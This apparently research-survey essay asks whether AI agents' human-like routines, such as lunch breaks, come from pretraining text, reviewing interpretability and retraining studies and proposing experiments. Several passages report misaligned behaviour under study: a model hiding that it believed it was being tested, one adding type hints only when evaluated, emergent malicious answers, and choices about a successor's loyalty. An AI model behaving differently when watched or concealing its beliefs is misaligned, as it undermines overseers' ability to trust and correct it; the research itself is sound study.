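The Assistant is the character that matters most for agents. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for where it lies among other characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and whale. For each role, they combined five prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. They averaged the activations over the replies that expressed the role, and separately over replies in the models' normal voice. To find what mainly distinguishes the characters, they used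 principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers, consultants and analysts. The Assistant lay near the far end, beyond almost all the professionals. The team then defined an Assistant Axis by subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average for normal replies − average for replies in other roles

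Steering the models along this axis changed who they claimed to be. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that a laboratory had developed it in China. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in "the vibrant city of São Paulo". When asked to act as a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Llama 3.3 70B was as likely to claim to be human as to invent a non-human identity, while Gemma 2 27B mostly chose non-human ones. With stronger steering, both Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, poetic style.

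So a model can take on a human past without any new training, although the prompts did assign it a profession. An agent that mentions its lunch may have moved part of the way in the same direction, away from the Assistant. Nobody seems to have measured this movement in agents, but Lu and colleagues measured it in simulated conversations. The models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, and moved away when users described emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. If agents mention human routines more as they move away from the Assistant, they should mention meals and tiredness more often after a conversation about emotional problems or their own nature than after an hour of debugging.

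The team used base models to test whether the axis already exists before post-training. They first had the base version of Gemma read replies written by the post-trained version, and found almost the same main directions. This means that the base model distinguishes the same kinds of characters when reading, though not necessarily that it would write them. They then steered two base models with the axis from post-trained models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose.

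Base models haven't been trained to play the Assistant, so in them the axis must represent something learned in pretraining, apparently helpful professionals. Lu and colleagues think post-training later added other associations, such as being an AI. That would fit the persona selection model, and it would mean that the Assistant has much in common with characters in the training text who go home at the end of the day.

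Lu and colleagues also developed a gentler form of steering that changes an activation only when it falls below a chosen level:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction, h · v measures how far the activation h extends along it, and τ is the lowest level allowed. In the earlier example, if v is the direction for tiredness and τ is 3, a tiredness level of 2 rises to 3, while a level of 4.5 stays the same. Replacing "min" with "max" turns the lower limit into an upper one.

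The team applied the lower limit to the Assistant Axis in Qwen and Llama, setting it at a level typical of the Assistant. When prompts asked the models to play a harmful character, the limit cut harmful replies by almost 60%, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. An upper limit on tiredness would be a better way to test whether tiredness explains an agent's lunch break than subtracting a whole vector, because it would leave the agent's internal states unchanged most of the time.

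### A rhyme chosen in advance

With all of these methods, researchers study one pattern at a time, but a lunch break might depend on several that act in sequence. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace such a sequence for a single prompt. Researchers replace parts of the network with features that approximate them, then estimate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the next word. This contribution is roughly the strength of the earlier feature times the strength of its connection to the later one. For example, if a feature for midday has a strength of 3, a connection of 0.4 to a feature for eating and a connection of −0.1 to one for continuing to work, it adds 1.2 to eating and subtracts 0.3 from working. The graph shows the larger contributions as arrows, which researchers test by changing the features in the real network.

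*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses this method on a rhyme. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So the model had planned the end of the line in advance and chose the words before it to fit.

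The same thing could happen when an agent takes a break. It might write about a long morning and its need for rest, and then stop working. The agent might have settled on the break before writing the first sentence and then written reasons that lead up to it, though a reader would assume that the reasons led to the decision. To find out, researchers would have to examine the activations before the explanation begins.

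However, a model planning a rhyme only has to plan a few words ahead, while an agent's lunch may be hours and thousands of words away. The Smallville program stored each day's plan as text, so the network didn't have to hold the lunch plan in its internal states all morning.

### Putting activations into words

More recent methods turn activations into words that a person can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. Researchers calculate how a small change in the activation at one layer affects the network's final layer, and average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This gives a table of numbers, J, for the layer. They then score every word in the vocabulary:

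word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the same table the network uses to turn its final activations into words. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into scores that add up to 1. The words with the highest scores describe the activation.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The model was apparently tracking its progress without writing it down. Such tracking could produce a routine that doesn't derive from human fatigue. An agent might stop halfway through a job to review its work, and only its description of the stop as a coffee break would have to come from human writing.

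The word "fictional" also appears in the lens when a post-trained Claude plays a character other than itself. If it appeared when a simulated shopkeeper said she was hungry, that would suggest the model was treating the hunger as part of a story. The lens has also shown "panic" in safety tests where the model's output didn't mention panic, so an agent may have something like a mood that it doesn't record in its diary.

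These results also help explain when an agent's account of its own behavior is worth believing. The patterns the lens finds are a small part of the network's activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude can describe these patterns when asked but is less able to report on the rest. With the patterns suppressed, the model still writes fluently but has trouble with complex reasoning. An agent might therefore explain a break accurately if it reasoned its way to taking one, but not if the break came from a habit of phrasing. The lens is incomplete because it covers only concepts that correspond to a single word piece.

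*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating activations into sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry useful information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method uncovered cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team confirmed such findings with independent methods.

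This method carries a particular risk of producing false descriptions of human-like routines. The training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, and the copy that writes it has learned from the same human text as the agent. If the copy describes an agent's state as "tired after a long morning", the tiredness may be in the activation, or the copy may have added it because people in stories are tired after long mornings. Researchers could check by deleting the phrase and testing whether the other copy still rebuilds the activation as accurately.

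Developers increasingly need such tools, because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and in December 2026 the team announced that it now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. Translating activations into text is going better than the attempt at a complete explanation, though Lindsey doesn't consider it reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A full account of how an agent comes to stop for lunch is therefore unlikely soon,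 but existing tools allow a narrower test.

### A test for tiredness

The test would start with passages from human diaries, letters and novels in which someone is tired. Researchers would match each with a passage by a similar writer about a similar scene in which nobody is tired. They would run an open model on both sets and look for features that are active only on the first set. A good candidate should respond to "I could hardly keep my eyes open" as well as to the word "tired", but not to metal fatigue or to evening scenes in which everybody is wide awake. They could look for a mealtime feature in the same way.

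The next step is to check whether the feature is active when an agent takes a break. The agent would need a clock and a long job, and its prompt shouldn't mention meals, rest or a human character. Researchers would run it many times and compare the runs where it took a break with those where it kept working. OpenAI used a similar comparison to study a model that sometimes gave malicious answers. Its researchers collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated which features contributed to the difference.

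The researchers should measure the feature for tiredness at the last moment before the two runs diverge. Once the agent has written "I'm exhausted", the feature will be active simply because the model is reading those words.

Finally, they would put an upper limit on the feature, at the level typical of rested characters, and run the agent again. Invented results might look like this:

| Change to the model | Runs with a break, out of 100 | Runs that finish the job, out of 100 |
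|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 85 |
| Limit on tiredness | 12 | 84 |
| Limit on a random feature of similar strength | 38 | 85 |
| Limit on a feature for evenings | 37 | 83 |

These results would mean that tiredness is a cause of most of the breaks. The random feature shows that interfering with the network isn't enough to prevent them, and the steady rate of finished jobs shows that the agent can still do the work. If only 30 runs had finished the job, the agent might have stopped taking breaks because it could no longer organise anything.

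A break should count only if the agent's behavior changes, such as when it leaves the job alone for a while. Otherwise, limiting the feature might seem to work when it had only removed the word "tired" from the agent's messages, and the agent still stopped at noon with some other excuse. Increasing the feature would help show whether the agent is repeating a script or playing a tired character, since a tired character should also write shorter messages and lose its temper more easily.

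Increasing a feature and suppressing it may not have opposite effects. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports several features that made a malicious model behave well when researchers increased them. Suppressing many of the same features in the original model did little to make it malicious. Likewise, increasing a feature might make an agent rest even if that feature doesn't contribute to the breaks the agent normally takes.

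### What a positive result would leave open

Results as clear as the invented ones would show that the agent uses a concept of tiredness that also applies to people in stories, but they would not establish that the lunch break came from pretraining. Post-training could still have taught the agent to apply that concept to a long coding job, much as Gemma's post-training made expressions of frustration more frequent. To check, researchers could give the base model a record of the agent's morning up to the break. If the feature also became active in the base model, the link between long work and tiredness would probably predate post-training.

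The test also couldn't identify the texts that produced the feature. Concept Influence could rank them, but a ranking for something so widespread would be hard to interpret.

A subtler problem is that researchers tend to find the concepts they can name. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used a fairly typical selection method. It ranked features by how much harmful training had changed them, took the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each subject area, and then picked from these by hand, favouring features whose descriptions mentioned things like harmful content, manipulation or a mocking tone. This makes sense for a study of harmful behaviour, but in a study of lunch breaks it would favour a feature described as "tired office worker" over one that nobody could describe, even if the second had a larger effect.

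Marks and colleagues raise a related concern about their own evidence. Concepts that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier for people to understand than concepts it first learns in post-training. If so, current methods will mostly find the pretraining concepts, and the corpus explanation will look stronger than it is. They compare this to the streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easiest to look. For example, post-training might teach an agent to pause whenever its record of the conversation gets too long. An autoencoder trained on novels and news would probably have no feature for that, but a feature for tiredness might be active at the same moments because long records resemble descriptions of long days.

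Several changes to the test would reduce this bias. Researchers could train a second autoencoder on records of agents at work, so that it could learn concepts that don't occur in human diaries. They could rank all the features by their effect on breaks before anyone reads the descriptions, and report how much of the effect comes from features without a clear meaning. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change behaviour, so checking these connections first might also save some computing time.

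Researchers can also skip autoencoders and study neurons, the network's own units. Most gave up on this because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its effect is consistent even though its triggers look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters.

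Studying neurons directly doesn't require anyone to choose text for training an autoencoder, so it would give researchers a fairer chance of finding a feature for pausing when the record gets long. They would still have to recognise the feature, and a neuron that adds the word "break" to an agent's output could fit either explanation.

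## Changing the training text and training again

Limiting a feature for tiredness could show that the feature makes an agent stop for lunch, but not whether the agent would stop if people had written about their days differently. Retraining on altered text would test that directly. If models that differ only in their training text consistently behave differently over several training runs, the text must be the cause.

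The main obstacle is cost. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained on 26.5 billion tokens of old books. Training took eight processors 90 hours and cost an estimated $1,440, or $2 per processor-hour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) needed about 20,000 processor-hours on faster hardware for each of their larger models, which would cost $40,000 even at the same hourly price. They couldn't afford to repeat their runs with different random starting numbers. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), it is prohibitively expensive to vary a language model's pretraining text systematically at the scale needed for statistically meaningful results.

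### AIs in the training text

Tice and colleagues tested whether a model behaves like the AIs described in its training text. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that a keyword list linked to AI or to sinister machines, about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to replace the lost text. For the other two, they added documents written by language models, such as mock news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, amounting to about 1% of the training text. The added documents showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

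They then described 4,174 situations to each model, told it that it was an AI and had it choose between two actions. For example, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered 2,671 of these situations, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per situation, and left out the other 1,503. The table gives how often each model chose the bad action:

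| Pretraining text | Covered situations | Other situations | Covered situations, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 12% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect even in situations the documents didn't cover, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. All four models then went through the same post-training, and about four fifths of the gap between this model and the baseline remained. This is good evidence that a tendency learned from pretraining text can persist in a finished assistant, although the post-training was much simpler than what leading companies use.

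Adding documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect, and after post-training this model behaved better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the training text includes plenty of it early on. Timing also mattered. When they added these documents only in the last 1% of training, the model chose badly almost three quarters of the time before post-training and 48% of the time afterwards.

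The team also tried adding novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These improved the model's choices much less than documents about the situations themselves, perhaps because most of a story is about something else. Diaries and novels are likewise mostly about things other than daily routines, although a corpus contains far more of them. The added accounts of AIs in a crisis affected the models' choices in a crisis, but hardly changed their scores for general traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness.

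### A chatbot that answers in German

Training a model on a statement about a behaviour can also change what the model does, even without examples of that behaviour. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They trained GPT-3 further on descriptions of the chatbots, but not on Pangolin's answers. Then they asked it in English to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German.

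Training on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot didn't make the model behave as described. Training on 300 different wordings instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", did so in 17% of tests across the seven chatbots, compared with about 2% before training. Small models could repeat the descriptions but were worse at acting on them. The need for varied wording fits the corpus explanation, since people describe their lunches in many ways.

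In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues ran a small version of what a test of routines would require. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the descriptions, omitting those of Pangolin for one copy. They then rewarded both for writing cheerful film reviews as Pangolin, with a reward about ten times as large for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. After 500 training steps, the copy trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time. The other never learned to get the larger reward. An agent could come to take lunch breaks in the same way, if pretraining makes it likely to try one and post-training then happens to reward it.

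Marks and colleagues describe a similar result by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints to Python code only when someone is evaluating it. Type hints are optional notes about the kind of data the code expects. After training, the model added them when the prompt stated or implied that an evaluation was under way. Marks and colleagues think this happens because statements about the Assistant, as well as examples of its replies, are evidence of what the character is like.

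In all of these experiments, though, the text described AIs, and Hua's documents named the model itself. Diaries describe people, so they could lead an agent to act as if it had a lunch break only if the model applied a fact about people to a character that it may represent as an AI. None of the experiments tested whether models do this.

A small amount of contrary training can also outweigh a large amount of description. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules instead of choosing the cheapest ship. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest ship was also the right choice under the charter. When the charter and the price later conflicted, the model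 followed the charter 90% of the time. But if 164 of the examples (2%) showed the cheapest ship being chosen against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

For two of the charter's seven rules, Baines and colleagues also removed all the documents that showed someone applying the rule and put general descriptions in their place. The training still made the model follow these rules more often, but less than it had with the examples. This limit may matter less for lunch, because stories and diaries are full of examples. The effect of the 164 examples matters more, because a few hundred post-training demonstrations of an assistant working straight through midday might cancel what the model learned from a great many novels.

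### A beautiful five days

Deleting text is harder to interpret than adding it, because a model may learn the same thing from what remains. Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied this problem with grammar in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*. They chose the construction in "a beautiful five days", which is unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun, and found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words. They trained small models with and without these examples, three times each, and repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same.

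A model passed a test item if it rated the correct phrase above four garbled versions, which would happen 6.25% of the time by chance. Models trained with the examples passed 70% of items, and models trained without them still passed 47%. Examples missed in the search can't easily explain the 47%, because Misra and Mahowald's conclusions didn't change when they simulated an imperfect search by replacing 300 of the examples with a scrambled word order.

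The models seem to have learned the construction from more common, related ones, such as "A few days is all we need", which also treats a plural as a single thing. When Misra and Mahowald removed such related sentences too, the models became worse at predicting the construction. Removing the same amount of other text made little difference.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to search for such helpful sentences. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they picked the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern, about 2.5% of their corpus. Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than retraining without similar sentences chosen at random, and the loss was larger for every pattern in all five repetitions. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare,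 removing 60,000 of the helpful sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 direct examples, although the latter removal still left many direct examples in the text.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) also reports that models performed well on a wide range of constructions without direct examples. But Sindlinger and colleagues found that indirect evidence wasn't enough for three of their four grammatical patterns.

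If an agent stopped taking lunch breaks after its model was retrained on the same text without the diaries, but otherwise worked as well as before, the diaries must have contributed to the breaks. If the breaks continued, the result would be less conclusive, because they might come from the remaining text or have nothing to do with pretraining.

### Computers who work from ten to six

Researchers could also train a model only on old text, which is easier than rewriting a corpus. Working hours, meals and housework have changed over the past century, so if routines come from text, the model's characters should follow the routines of the period. Prompting a modern model to play a Victorian wouldn't be enough. According to *Lüshi-1840* (2026), Underwood and colleagues argue that neither prompting nor further training removes a modern model's anachronisms.

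Several groups have trained models from scratch on period text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the largest model in the table in *Introducing talkie*, and Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of nineteenth-century Polish, also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoff years.

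| Model | Parameters | Text ends in | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 80 billion |
| GPT-1914 | 0.77 billion | 1914 | 26.5 billion |

Nobody seems to have studied the daily life that these models describe. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on 2,344 historical events, and Levine and colleagues measured how improbable Talkie rated events from different decades. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* covers Talkie's idea of the future, in which people in 2026 have steamships and penny novels. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people predict the moral judgements of either Talkie or a modern model. Those who interacted with Talkie became less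 inclined to believe that people used to be more moral.

Two published conversations do mention routines. In Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), Talkie advises that a gentleman should make social calls no more than once a fortnight in winter and once a month in summer. When a Hacker News user asked about the future of computers, Talkie answered as if computers were people who do calculations for a living, and predicted steady office work with hours "from ten to six". It gave computers a working day because writing from before 1931 used the word for people with that job.

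However, the rule about paying calls may not come from pretraining. According to the model card *talkie-1930-13b-it*, the chat version was post-trained on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals and similar books. The developers also used a language model to judge its answers, and if that model was modern, its judgments could have favoured modern habits.

Old text also covers some lives much better than others. In a 1929 article from *The Nation*, presented on the website History Matters, Paul Blanshard recorded the day of a South Carolina cotton mill worker who did her housework after a long day at the mill. A manual on social visits wouldn't help a model reproduce her day. Researchers should therefore compare a period model's characters with records of several kinds of life.

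Researchers could run a simple test using a method from Smallville, where the model continued a numbered list of a character's plans for the day. Even a model without post-training can do this. Researchers would have Talkie and a modern model each continue a list for the same shopkeeper, and compare when she opens the shop, eats and does the washing. They should compare times rather than the names of meals, because "dinner" in old books often means the midday meal.

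The result would be hard to interpret because, as Yakura and colleagues point out, no available model differs from a period model only in its cutoff date. Talkie learned from books, newspapers, patents and court cases instead of web pages, so any unusual hours its shopkeeper keeps might come from the genre rather than the period. Its text also spans about a century, and *Chronologic* (2026) finds Talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade. The Ranke-4B family comes closer to a controlled comparison, but daily life may not have changed enough between 1913 and 1946 for a difference to show.

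If Talkie's shopkeeper did keep the hours of an earlier period, that would be evidence that the training text determines a character's daily routine. It would not explain why an agent that isn't playing a human character stops for lunch.

### Moving lunch to four o'clock

No one seems to have changed the descriptions of daily life in a corpus and retrained a model to see how an agent's day changes. A good experiment would start with one open corpus and compare four versions of it:

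- **Original:** the text stays as it is.
- **Removed:** researchers delete diaries, letters and stories that describe people's days, and repeat other text to keep the length the same.
- **Neutral:** these documents stay, but neutral text replaces anything that gives the time or order of daily activities. Characters still get hungry and eat.
- **Moved:** people have lunch at four o'clock, in restaurant opening hours and school timetables as well as in diaries.

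All the models would then get the same post-training and run in the same agent program, with a clock and a long job. The prompt would describe a human shopkeeper in half of the runs and an AI assistant in the other half, and neither prompt would mention food or rest. The AI assistant runs would test whether training text about people changes how a model behaves as an AI, which the Pangolin experiments did not test.

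Researchers should train five sets of four models, giving all the models in a set the same random starting numbers. If the text made no difference, a comparison between two versions would favour the predicted direction in about half of the sets. The probability of it doing so in all five would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. With only four sets, the probability would be about 6%, above the customary 5% threshold. At $2 per processor-hour, training the 20 models would cost about $800,000 if they were the size of those that Tice and colleagues trained, or about $29,000 if they were the size of GPT-1914.

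The candidate causes predict different results:

| Cause of the lunch break | Removed | Neutral | Moved | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | No change | No change | Still at noon | Breaks stop when designers take lunch out of the program's schedule |
| Prompt | No change | No change | Still at noon | Breaks stop when the prompt changes |
| Pretraining text | Fewer breaks | Fewer breaks, or irregular ones | At four | Breaks also occur before post-training |
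| Post-training alone | No change | No change | Still at noon | No breaks before post-training |
| Post-training that brings out a habit from pretraining | Fewer breaks | Fewer breaks, or irregular ones | At four | Breaks are rare before post-training and common afterwards |

Causes can also combine in other ways. For example, if the program requests an hourly schedule without mentioning lunch, the agent may take a lunch break only because of that request, but choose the time based on its pretraining text.

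The moved version would give the clearest evidence. A model that had become worse at imitating people might take lunch breaks less often or more erratically, but it wouldn't move them to four o'clock. In the removed version, that loss of ability could by itself explain why a model takes fewer breaks. Tice and colleagues saw something similar when they removed text about AI. That model's answers to personality questions were closer to chance, probably because it had little idea of how an AI would behave.

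Training on the neutral version would help show whether the routines come from learned scripts or from a simulated character. The model couldn't learn the usual order of events from this text, but a simulated character could still get hungry and stop to eat at irregular times.

Leakage would be a problem for every altered version. A word search would miss some mealtimes, and a language model used to rewrite the documents might put some lunches back at noon because that is when lunch usually happens in its own training text. Researchers could adapt Misra and Mahowald's check by leaving a known number of noon lunches in some copies of the altered text. If it took a million noon lunches to bring back the agent's noon break, a few thousand missed by the search wouldn't matter.

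The post-training data needs the same search, since Baines and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with 164 examples. Identical post-training may also affect each model differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examines how the last part of the pretraining text changes how much later training erodes a model's tendency to refuse requests. Researchers should therefore spread the altered documents evenly through the corpus and test every model before and after post-training.

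Small models could also give a misleading negative result. Berglund and colleagues found that larger models were better at acting on descriptions, and Baines and colleagues' smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, didn't change its behaviour however much descriptive text they used. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to work as agents with tools. An affordable version of the experiment would therefore need a very simple agent program, perhaps one that only has the model choose the next activity.

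A much cheaper first step would be to train an existing open model on another billion tokens in which people have lunch at four. In proportion to the runs by Tice and colleagues, this would take about 36 processor-hours and cost less than $100, excluding the cost of writing the text. The extra training couldn't erase what the model had already learned about lunch at noon, but it could test whether descriptions of people affect an agent at all. If the shopkeeper began to eat at four while the AI assistant kept working as before, the model would be applying what it had learned about people only to human characters.
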